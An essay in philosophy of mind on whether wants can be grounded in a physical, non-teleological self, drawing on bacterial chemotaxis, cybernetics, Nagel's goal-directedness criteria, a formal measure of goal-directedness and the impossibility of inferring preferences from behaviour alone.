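# Can an agent's wants be grounded in a physical, non-teleological account of the self?

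## Why would wants be a problem for a physical self?

A want, or desire, is a state that the world can satisfy or frustrate. Someone who wants tea, for example, gets what they want if they drink some. People explain most of what they do by their wants, as in "she went to the kitchen because she wanted tea." Many philosophers also hold that people are entirely physical, made of the same atoms as rocks and subject to the same laws. Physicists describe atoms by mass, charge, position and motion, none of which is a purpose. Naturalists, who try to account for minds using only the resources of the natural sciences, therefore face the question of how something made only of such parts can want anything.

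The question is separate from the better-known problem of consciousness, because someone who set aside what thirst feels like would still have to explain what makes it thirst *for water*.

### The self as a pattern

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), pointed out that the matter in a person's body changes while its arrangement lasts. Food and air become tissue, and the tissue breaks down and leaves the body. In his words, "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves." He compared the body's individuality to that of a flame rather than a stone. A physical pattern, in this sense, is an arrangement of matter and activity that can stay the same while the matter in it changes. Whether having the same pattern makes someone the same person over time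 is a separate dispute, and the problem about wants arises however that dispute is settled.

Wiener's word "perpetuate" covers two different things, upkeep and copying. A human body holds its temperature near 98.6 °F, and its oxygen, carbon dioxide and salt within narrow limits, by negative feedback, in which a departure from the usual level sets off changes that shrink the departure. Cells copy themselves by dividing, and if experimenters separate the first two cells of a frog embryo, each will grow into a complete frog. Wiener argued that one might in principle telegraph a man by sending his pattern and rebuilding it out of new matter at the far end.

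A self-propagating pattern is one whose activity keeps it going, makes more of it, or both. A mule keeps itself going for decades but leaves no offspring, while a Pacific salmon spawns and then dies. The claim that living things "want to continue" is therefore ambiguous, because continuing could mean staying alive or leaving copies, and for the salmon these conflict. Theorists who treat upkeep as the mark of life speak of autopoiesis, or self-production, while those who start from natural selection put copying first.

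### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* does both, and it also does something that looks much like wanting. When sugar is more concentrated on one side of it than the other, it drifts toward the sugar. Biologists call such movement chemotaxis, and the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* lists maltose, ribose, galactose and glucose among the sugars that attract the cell.

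Rotary motors turn each cell's six to eight flagella, which are stiff filaments. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments gather into a bundle and drive the cell forward in a "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" on the spot and ends up pointing in a different direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives a mean run of about one second and 35 micrometres, and a mean tumble of about a tenth of a second. The cell can't hold a course for long, because jostling by water molecules can turn it by as much as 90° in ten seconds. In a uniform solution, the cell moves in a random walk.

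In a gradient the walk acquires a bias. The cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends while it swims, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains, so the comparison happens over time. *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* sets out the chain of reactions:

1. Receptor proteins span the cell membrane. One of them, Tar, responds to maltose.
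2. An active receptor switches on an enzyme at its inner end, CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a small signalling protein, CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate attached binds to the motors and reverses them, which produces a tumble. Another enzyme, CheZ, strips the phosphate off again.
4. Sugar at the receptor quiets CheA. Less CheY then carries phosphate, tumbles become rarer, and the current run lasts longer.

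If this were the whole mechanism, a cell in a uniformly rich spot would keep tumbling too rarely. But the enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. Tar has four sites for these groups, and each added group pushes the receptor back toward activity, offsetting the sugar. Methylation trails the sugar level by a few seconds, a delay that Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015) describe as a short-term memory in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. The receptor's activity therefore depends on how the present concentration differs from the recent one. Runs that happen to lead toward more sugar last longer than runs that lead away from it, so the cell drifts toward higher concentrations.

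The whole explanation consists of collisions, changes of shape and reactions. The sugar farther up, which the cell has not yet reached, plays no part in it.

Krembel and colleagues also ran an experiment that complicates quick claims about what the cell wants. They set up a gradient of methylaspartate, which attracts the cells although they do not metabolise it. Colonies whose Tar receptors had all four methylation sites spread about twice as far up the gradient as down it, while colonies with all four sites disabled spread equally far in both directions.

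### Explanation without ends

A teleological explanation explains something by the end it serves or aims at (*telos* is Greek for "end"). Glick's *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* gives the plainest kind of case, drinking water because one is thirsty and has the goal of not being thirsty. McDonough's *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (2009) gives examples that need no thinker: a heat-seeking missile swerves left to hit its target, and, in the old physics, stones fall to reach their natural place. Purposes, functions and goals each imply a state of affairs that would count as success, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025), but nothing in the chemistry of CheA and CheY counts as success.

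The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) repeats the biologist Ernst Mayr's list of reasons to be suspicious of teleological explanations. They seem to require a special life-force, to assume a mind where there is none, and to make a later outcome cause an earlier event. The life-force and the backward causation also put them in conflict with mechanism. On the usual account, Bacon, Descartes and Spinoza rejected ends in physics in the seventeenth century, and mechanics then eliminated them.

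*Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman, 2023) describes a late revival of teleology in physics. In the 1740s, Pierre Maupertuis proposed that nature always uses as little "action" as possible, where a moving particle's action is its mass times its speed, added up along its path. For this to show that nature is economical, action had to be a kind of resource, it had to be at a minimum in every case, and the rule had to cover all physical processes. Veldman argues that these three conditions are mathematically incompatible, and that physicists gave up the idea of an economical nature for that reason.

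They kept the principle. In its modern form the action is

$$S = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} (T - V)\,dt, \qquad \delta S = 0,$$

where $T$ is kinetic energy and $V$ potential energy. Fix where a ball starts and where it ends up, and consider every path between. The ball's actual path is one where a slight change of route leaves $S$ unaltered to first order. For a thrown ball this gives the familiar parabola, just as Newton's laws do. It can look as though the ball's destination were helping to explain its flight.

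Glick thinks the appearance is misleading, for two reasons. The condition $\delta S = 0$ can hold at a maximum as well as at a minimum, so the path need not be the one with the least action or in any obvious sense the best. And the destination is a premise that the physicist supplies, not the ball's target. Glick would class the principle with the conservation laws, as a constraint on whole histories, though he does not claim to have excluded every teleological reading. If he is right, physicists can explain an event partly by reference to later times without invoking anything that would count as success for the ball.

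### What a want involves

Philosophers usually separate wants from beliefs by their "direction of fit". In Elizabeth Anscombe's standard example, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects the contents of his basket (Thompson 1998, *Intention*). A belief is like the detective's list, and a want is like the shopper's.

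Turning the picture into a definition has proved hard. Michael Smith tried a causal definition: a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to last and to dispose the person to bring *p* about. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) reply that an experienced driver can see shimmering "puddles" on a hot road and still believe the road is dry. The perception dislodges the belief only if the driver accepts it, and accepting it already involves believing something, so the definition is circular. Their counterexample for desire is a fair-weather fan, who really wants her team to win but stops wanting it once the team starts losing.

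The alternative is that beliefs *ought* to fit the world and the world *ought* to fit desires. But the chemistry of the bacterium contains no "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports little sign of agreement coming. Both sides can accept the thinner definition, that a want is a state that is satisfied if the world comes to match it and frustrated if not.

Even the thin definition has two awkward consequences for a physical account.

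The object of a want may never exist. The same encyclopedia entry mentions someone who desires that pi be a rational number, and someone who desires never to have been born. A collision requires two bodies, but Nora can want a cup of tea that nobody will ever brew. Saying that her present want, rather than the future tea, sends her to the kitchen avoids backwards causation, but it doesn't explain what makes her present state a want *for tea*. Her want is also very specific, in that there seems to be a fact about whether having the tea, drinking it someday, or drinking it soon would satisfy her.

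A want can also be frustrated. If the kettle breaks, Nora does not get what she wanted, even though every molecule in the kitchen has behaved as the laws of physics require. An asteroid that misses the Earth, by contrast, has not failed at anything. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain the difficulty by noting that science describes what happened and what will happen, whereas describing behaviour by its goals allows that it may go wrong.

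### Four claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle comes down to four claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. The self is a physical pattern, and physics fully explains what it does without mentioning ends.
2. A pattern that physics fully explains in this way has no aims and cannot fail.
3. Wants involve aims and can fail.
4. The self has wants.

The first two claims together imply that the self has no aims and cannot fail. If the third is also true, the self has no wants and the fourth is false, so the four claims cannot all be true.

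Dualists and vitalists reject the claim that the self is a physical pattern with a complete physical explanation. Dualists believe the self includes a nonphysical mind, while vitalists believe living things depend on an additional force, such as the biologist Hans Driesch's "entelechy".

According to the largest group of replies, the physics is right but does not rule out aims. Different replies in this group locate aims in behaviour, in self-maintenance, in natural selection, in the circuits of the brain, or in the mathematics of the free energy principle, a theory on which living things act so as to keep their sensory states unsurprising. McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) is in this group and treats wants as physical things or events with a characteristic nested structure. Another reply in the group, a popular one, is that wants are real at a higher level of description, where one predicts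 a system by treating it as a rational agent, which Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

Others accept that the self has no aims in any demanding sense and deny that wants require them. On the simplest theory in the encyclopedia's entry on desire, wanting something is just being disposed to act so as to bring it about. A disposition is no more mysterious than the brittleness of glass, and it doesn't imply an aim, since a glass that never breaks hasn't failed at anything. One objection is that a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Eliminativists deny that there are any wants and hold that everyday talk of them is a mistaken theory of why people act.

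Of the four claims, the one that moves from "explained without ends" to "has no aims" seems to rest more on intuition than on argument. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Angry Atoms* (2008), someone who has never heard of neurons or computers says, "Atoms can push on your arm, but they can't make you want anything." Yudkowsky presents this intuition to answer it. A chess program works out its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those replies. It scores the farthest positions by a simple rule, such as counting pieces, and traces back to the move that leads to the best score it can force. The transistors only move charge, yet the program's present move depends on positions that do not exist and mostly never will.

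This answers the worry about absent objects as far as behaviour is concerned, which is all Yudkowsky claims. It is less helpful in explaining failure. If a fault reversed the scoring, the program would play to lose. Physically, it would be a machine that reaches low scores as reliably as it used to reach high ones, and calling it broken seems to require referring to what the programmers wanted. The answer also doesn't extend to *E. coli*, which has no search tree and no model of the places ahead of it, only a chemical trace of the last few seconds, so either the bacterium wants nothing or wanting requires less than planning.

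### Four tests

An account of wants has to decide such cases on principle, and there are four things to ask of it.

The *boundary* test concerns which systems have wants. *The Road to Wanting*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a rock rolling downhill "wants" to reach the bottom only as a figure of speech. It distinguishes the rock from an object that kept changing course to get round ravines, and counts even a thermostat as "wantlike". The thermostat and the bacterium share goal-directedness, a tendency to reach or keep an outcome from many starting points and despite disturbance. The account must settle whether that is enough for a want.

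The *content* test concerns what is wanted. A bacterium swimming toward maltose might want maltose, food, survival, descendants, or merely a lower level of phosphate on its CheY. In sugar water these mostly go together, but on the methylaspartate plates the cell gets the attractant without getting any food from it.

Under the *failure* test, an account should specify what counts as frustrating the want. A cell that reaches methylaspartate, which attracts it but doesn't feed it, has succeeded if it wants attractant and failed if it wants food. The mutant with four disabled sites spreads evenly in all directions. An account should let us determine whether something has gone wrong with the mutant or it just has different chemistry, without relying on what the experimenter expected.

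The *efficacy* test is whether the want makes any difference. Receptors, CheA, CheY and methyl groups already account for how often the cell tumbles. If wanting sugar is a further cause, the chemistry should leave some tumble unexplained, and biologists have no reason to think it does. If it is not a further cause, then "it swam that way because it wanted sugar" needs another reading to be true.

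## Can a system's goals be read off its behaviour?

One way to fit goals into a physical world is to look for them in behaviour. If having a goal is just behaving in a certain pattern, physicists can explain a system's every movement without mentioning its goal, and the system still has that goal, just as a rope still has a knot when someone describes it fibre by fibre. Researchers could also observe the pattern from outside, in both animals and machines.

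### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned this idea into a definition.

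"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes studying an object solely by its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and *passive* otherwise, like the motion of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in space or time with another object or event. By this standard, a clock has no purpose of its own, even if its maker had one, because its hands do not move toward a final condition. A gun has none either, since it can be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have a purpose.

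A target-seeking torpedo steers by negative feedback. It receives signals from the target, registers how far off course it is, and moves its rudder to reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by this kind of feedback. Each turn of the rudder depends on signals that have already arrived, so Rosenblueth and colleagues could keep the concept of purpose while dropping the idea that a cause can come after its effect, which they blamed for teleology's bad reputation.

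Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard, and overshoot further on the other side, missing the light after a series of growing swings. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the patient's hand swings more and more widely and the water spills.

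The spill counts as a failure only because everyone in the room knows that the patient was trying to drink, which weakens what looked like a promising start on the failure test. Rosenblueth and colleagues traced the concept of purpose to voluntary action. People who pick up a glass choose a purpose and their muscles follow, which they called "a physiological fact". On this account, anyone who hopes to explain human wants by feedback has to start from a human want.

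### A marble in a bowl

Later theorists, including Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, tried to describe the pattern without relying on an observer's interpretation. Nagel's criteria, plasticity and persistence, became standard. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the state. For example, mammals' blood is about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, until the level is back near 90%.

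A thermostat meets both criteria, since it brings a house to the set temperature from above or below and runs the heater longer if somebody opens a window. *E. coli* meets them too, since it drifts toward sugar from any side and recovers after random knocks turn it round. But so does a marble in a bowl, which settles at the bottom from anywhere on the side and settles there again if flicked. Nagel admitted that if such cases counted, the label would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be useless.

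He tried to exclude them by requiring more complexity, in the form of independent variables. Bedau finds a counterexample to each possible reading of this requirement.

If at least two independent variables must govern a goal-directed system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the local temperature (which changes the length of the band) both affect its swing. If the system must instead have two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and the muscles, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other. Nagel's last proposal was that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the system's own structure and not merely from laws of nature. A steam engine's governor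 meets this condition because it stops correcting the engine's speed if someone disconnects it, but the condition doesn't exclude the marble in a bowl, since smashing the bowl also stops the correction.

The 1943 classification excludes the marble for a different reason. The marble's return to the bottom is passive, because the energy comes from whoever flicked it. This test is better than counting variables, but its result depends on what counts as part of the object. One of Bedau's more elaborate pendulums swings above a battery-powered electromagnet, and whether the pendulum supplies any of its own energy depends on whether the battery is part of it.

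In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that goals always depend on such decisions. A goal-directed system goes from many possible initial states to a few final ones, so its entropy, which here measures how many states it might be in, goes down. But the laws of physics are reversible, so information about the initial state can't vanish and has to pass to something outside the system.

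Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers of gas who lets molecules through from right to left but never back. However the molecules start out, they end up on the left. If an observer treats the gas alone as the system, its entropy falls and the gas behaves as though it "wants" to shrink. If the observer also includes the demon, whose memory now records where the molecules were, the system's entropy stays the same and the goal disappears. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw a system's borders.

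Once someone has drawn a border around a system, whether the entropy inside it falls is a matter of fact. A mouse's skin is also there whether or not anyone draws a border around the mouse. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that the goal is only in the observer's mind.

Behaviour alone does not determine the border between a system and its surroundings, and almost any border allows a goal to be ascribed. On Samengo's account, any local drop in entropy, however trivial, is enough for an observer to ascribe one.

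Under Nagel's criteria, too, a malfunctioning system can count as succeeding. If a thermostat is ten degrees out and holds the house at 60°F, its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 60°F, so by the criteria 60°F is its goal and it is achieving it. Bedau makes the general point that a defective system would count as directed to the wrong goal.

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would do the animal some good, and it seems right to say that the organ would have a function. Only a thing with interests of its own can benefit in this way. In Bedau's view, a plant has interests and the whirlpool in a draining bath does not, although both need a supply of water.

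This view accounts well for failure, since an organ that makes the animal fall over has plainly failed the animal. But it means goals can't be read off behaviour, because the marble moves in the same way inside the animal and outside it. Naturalists would also have to explain why the plant has interests and the whirlpool doesn't, which Bedau says would take a theory of value.

### The empty mousehole

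In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Richard Taylor (1950) noticed that the cyberneticians had defined behaviour so broadly that a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. That definition is easy to fix, but Taylor and another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, also raised two difficulties in the 1950s that have held up much better.

One problem with reading goals off behaviour is that the goal may not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behavior." But a cat can wait at a mousehole when there is no mouse behind the wall, and explorers have looked for cities that were never built. The cat and the explorers receive no signals from the goal, and they can't reach a correlation with something that isn't there.

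The natural fix is to replace the outside object with an internal standard. A thermostat in a freezing house needs no signal from air at 70°F, because the setting of its switch is enough. Perhaps the cat likewise has something in its head that a mouse would match. This may well be right, but it makes the goal depend on internal structure, which the cyberneticians had set out to ignore.

The other difficulty is that the same behaviour fits too many goals. Suppose a torpedo steers by engine noise, turning toward whichever of its two microphones picks up the louder sound. Its goal might be to reach the ship, to reach the source of the noise, or to have both microphones register the same loudness. Normally it achieves all three at once. A noisy decoy would separate the ship from the noise, and the torpedo would go for the decoy. The navy would say that the decoy had fooled it, but someone who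 knew only the torpedo's behaviour would have no reason to agree. Taylor suspected that people can pick out the goal of an inanimate thing only by tacitly bringing in human purposes, which in this case means the navy's purpose of sinking ships.

Taylor preferred to define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that comes from an agent's desires and beliefs. On this definition, a cat can be seeking a mouse even when the hole is empty, because it wants a mouse and believes one is there. But the definition relies on desires, so it can't explain what they are.

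### Fields that direct the things inside them

A more recent theory is meant to explain what makes plastic and persistent behaviour possible. Its leading example, in Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control*, is a dung beetle, which has to get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle holds its course over stones and through grass. It needs neurons in its brain to do this, but they don't contain the information about which way to go. That information comes from polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upward, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

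According to Babcock and McShea's "field theory", every goal-directed system consists of a smaller entity moving within a larger field that directs it. The field extends everywhere the entity might stray, so it can correct the entity's course from any of those places. For example, sunlight is the field that directs a sunflower as it turns. In an embryo, chemical gradients much larger than any one cell guide the cells as they move and change type.

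*Machine wanting* had already applied the idea to people. It argues that, if the theory is right, human behaviour driven by wants probably involves a behaviour-generating mechanism contained within a neural field. The mechanism is partly independent of the field, so it can deviate and return. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out. The other is swimming away from noisy children, perhaps directed by a large-scale neural field that corresponds to wanting peace and quiet, with a motor control centre nested inside it. On their view, both movements are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer acts as an agent, because the field directing that movement is part of the swimmer.

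Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree, since gravity directs it to the bottom. They count *E. coli* as an agent to some degree because it has layers of internal structure that control its flagella. The marble is therefore not a counterexample to their account, but "goal-directed" has become a very weak description, and the account must rely on internal fields to distinguish agents from rocks and marbles.

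The theory explains the content of goals less well. The same polarised light could guide a beetle toward the dung pile or away from it. Whatever makes "away from the dung" the beetle's goal must therefore be in the beetle, and Babcock and McShea themselves say that knowing the field is not enough to predict whether an entity in it will be goal-directed. The neural field has the same problem. It can exist without the thing wanted, which is an advantage over the torpedo's signals, but being larger than the motor centre and surrounding it doesn't make it a want for quiet rather than for exercise.

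The evidence is also stronger for beetles than for human wants. The head shields are good evidence that beetles depend on the sky. To test a human want in the same way, researchers would have to block the proposed neural field, leave the motor centre working, and see whether the person's movements lost their direction. Babcock and McShea offer no such experiment, and their neural field for wanting quiet remains a conjecture.

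### From thermostats to beavers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares) avoids the question of where wanting begins by speaking of "wantlike" behaviour, which comes in degrees. A thermostat shows a little of this behaviour, but it doesn't predict anything, compare possible actions, or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater forever.

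The *Sphex* wasp is next up the scale. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that the wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He repeated this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver is more flexible still, treating a leak as something to stop by whatever means work and trying different twigs if the first ones break. They think natural selection keeps producing such animals because general strategies for reaching an outcome overcome more obstacles than fixed scripts do.

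Fabre's wasps show that goals can be hard to infer from behaviour. The two colonies would have looked the same until somebody moved the cricket. Even the wasp that adapted might have been following a slightly more complicated script, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, so her behaviour does not settle whether delivering the cricket was her goal.

They also warn against confusing a device's goals with its maker's. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue wanted fame and promotions, while Deep Blue searched for moves. In this case, it is easy to decide whether a goal belongs to the engineers or the machine, because people know how both work.

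### A score for goal-directedness

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it should be measurable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that one may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict it. Its measure is, roughly, how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does.

To use it, a researcher picks out the system's decisions and proposes a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it would be for the system. Because a clumsy animal can still have goals, the researcher considers every level of success the system could have, rather than assuming perfect competence. For each level, the researcher works out the most random policy that achieves it, where a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The score comes from the policy that best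 predicts the system's real behaviour.

For a single decision among $n$ options, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $S$ is the situation, $D$ is the decision, $U$ is the utility and $\beta$ is competence. At $\beta=0$ the model chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more reliably.

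Take a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. It turns toward the cheese 80% of the time. Let the utility be $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. The model that fits best also turns toward the cheese 80% of the time, so

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}=0.8,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \beta=\ln 2 .$$

The score is then

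$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac12\;\approx\;-0.500+0.693\;=\;0.193 .$$

The score is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A mouse that always found the cheese would score $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, and one that turned at random would score 0. The score can be treated as evidence. A record of 16 correct turns in 20 trials is about 47 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random turning.

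The measure has some attractive properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. But the measure still has the earlier problem of too many goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system will score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For instance, if the mouse can get fed only by reaching a certain square, it will look at least as strongly directed toward the square as toward food.

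MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and looked at the best policy for each size. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because an easier goal provides less evidence that anything is aiming at it. But the score stayed high when they let an algorithm search for the highest-scoring utility function. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better, and scored higher, than the broader goal for which the policy was best.

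The score also doesn't distinguish seeking from avoiding. A mouse that turns away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.193, with $\beta=-\ln 2$. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

### Cheese that isn't there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the measure on unusual cases, including a grid with no cheese. Every route there does equally well at getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They think this makes the measure too permissive, since it would count any agent as directed toward anything the agent can't influence.

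That charge seems weak, because every such mouse scores zero under MacDermott and colleagues' theorem. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that case, so all behaviours tie. But a tie at zero may mean only that the behaviour provides no evidence.

The zero is a problem for another reason. If one mouse searches every corner of the empty grid and another goes to sleep, both score zero for cheese, although the first surely seems to want some. The 1943 definition failed for the cat at the empty mousehole because the absent mouse couldn't send signals. The measure fails similarly, because nothing a mouse in the grid does can affect whether it gets cheese that isn't there.

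MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence is not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. One could put cheese in the grid, see what each mouse does, and then say that the searching mouse had the same disposition all along. This works well for cheese, but not for someone who wants pi to be a rational number, because no experimenter can set up a world in which it is.

In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how one formalises this, because its choices lead through different states that all have the same utility. Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in one grid. If one walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing, and the other mouse has to guess which. Each mouse's best move depends on its model of the other, and the calculations quickly become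 unmanageable.

Their most general objection is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of the cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. However we describe the goal, we can add another condition and ask whether the mouse wants that too.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The cases support only the weaker conclusion that the score depends heavily on which variables a researcher chooses, which MacDermott and colleagues already say. Nothing in the score justifies choosing cheese rather than calories as a variable, but once the variables are fixed, how well a goal predicts behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

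### Maximising one thing or minimising its opposite

An observer could know exactly what an agent would do in every possible state of its environment and still be unable to work out what the agent wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a value to each action in each state, and represents what the agent wants. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and represents how the agent pursues what it wants, including any biases and mistakes. The pair $(p,R)$ explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

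Now define an opposite planner, $-p$, which does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi .$$

A planner that minimises the negative of a reward therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises the reward itself. Suppose Nora's reward is 1 for tea, 0.4 for juice and 0 for water. If she maximises it, she chooses tea. She also chooses tea if her reward is $-1$ for tea, $-0.4$ for juice and 0 for water, and she minimises it. In the second case, she chooses tea because it is the drink she hates most.

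Any reward function fits if it is paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. More observation can't help, because the observer already knows everything the agent would do.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, and the second Nora does sound contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Adding two minus signs turns a program for $(p,R)$ into a program for $(-p,-R)$, and the same change turns a program for $(-p,-R)$ into one for $(p,R)$. So the two pairs are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language.

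Simplicity also favours some pairs that nobody would accept:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- The agent wants to do precisely what it does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The agent wants *not* to do what it does at each moment, and always fails.

Each of these takes little more than a description of $\pi$, and every correct explanation has to contain enough information to produce $\pi$. A sensible explanation probably needs more. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. To treat this as a bias, the planner has to specify how strong the effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation needs this extra information but do not prove it, and they concede that someone could rig a programming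 language to make any chosen pair short.

This result undermines the failure test, because the same movements can belong to an agent that never fails, one that always fails, or one that has no goals to fail at.

An agent's wants can't be defined as whatever its behaviour tends to bring about. That definition would make maximising $R$ and minimising $-R$ two notations for the same want, so the second Nora would want tea after all. This seems fair for an agent that makes no mistakes, but it gives the wrong answer for a smoker who wants to quit and keeps smoking, because the smoker's behaviour brings about more smoking. To say that the smoker has a frustrated want, one must separate what the smoker is aiming at from what goes wrong along the way, and behaviour alone doesn't show which is which.

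### Assumptions, experiments and insides

Engineers usually avoid the problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. In inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from behaviour, researchers commonly assume that people are more likely to choose better actions. For the mouse, this means assuming that $\beta$ is positive, so an animal that mostly turns toward cheese must like it. But people's mistakes are often systematic, and a program that treats them as random will infer a preference from a repeated error.

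Armstrong and Mindermann haven't given up on finding better assumptions. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as reasonable. By the theorem, they can't have learned these from observation alone. Shared assumptions are enough for predicting people, but that doesn't show that the assumptions are true of the person rather than just convenient for the interpreter. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, with nothing to decide between them.

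Experiments can narrow down the possible goals further. A mouse that runs as eagerly to cheese-scented wax as to cheese is probably following the smell, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions may distinguish real goals from ones that only happen to predict behaviour in one setting. Everitt and colleagues, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard describe, first measure an agent's capabilities and then how willingly it uses them on a task. This helps to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of interest, if the agent tries its best during the first stage. But no change to the surroundings will distinguish an agent that maximises $R$ from one that minimises $-R$, because both will respond in the same way.

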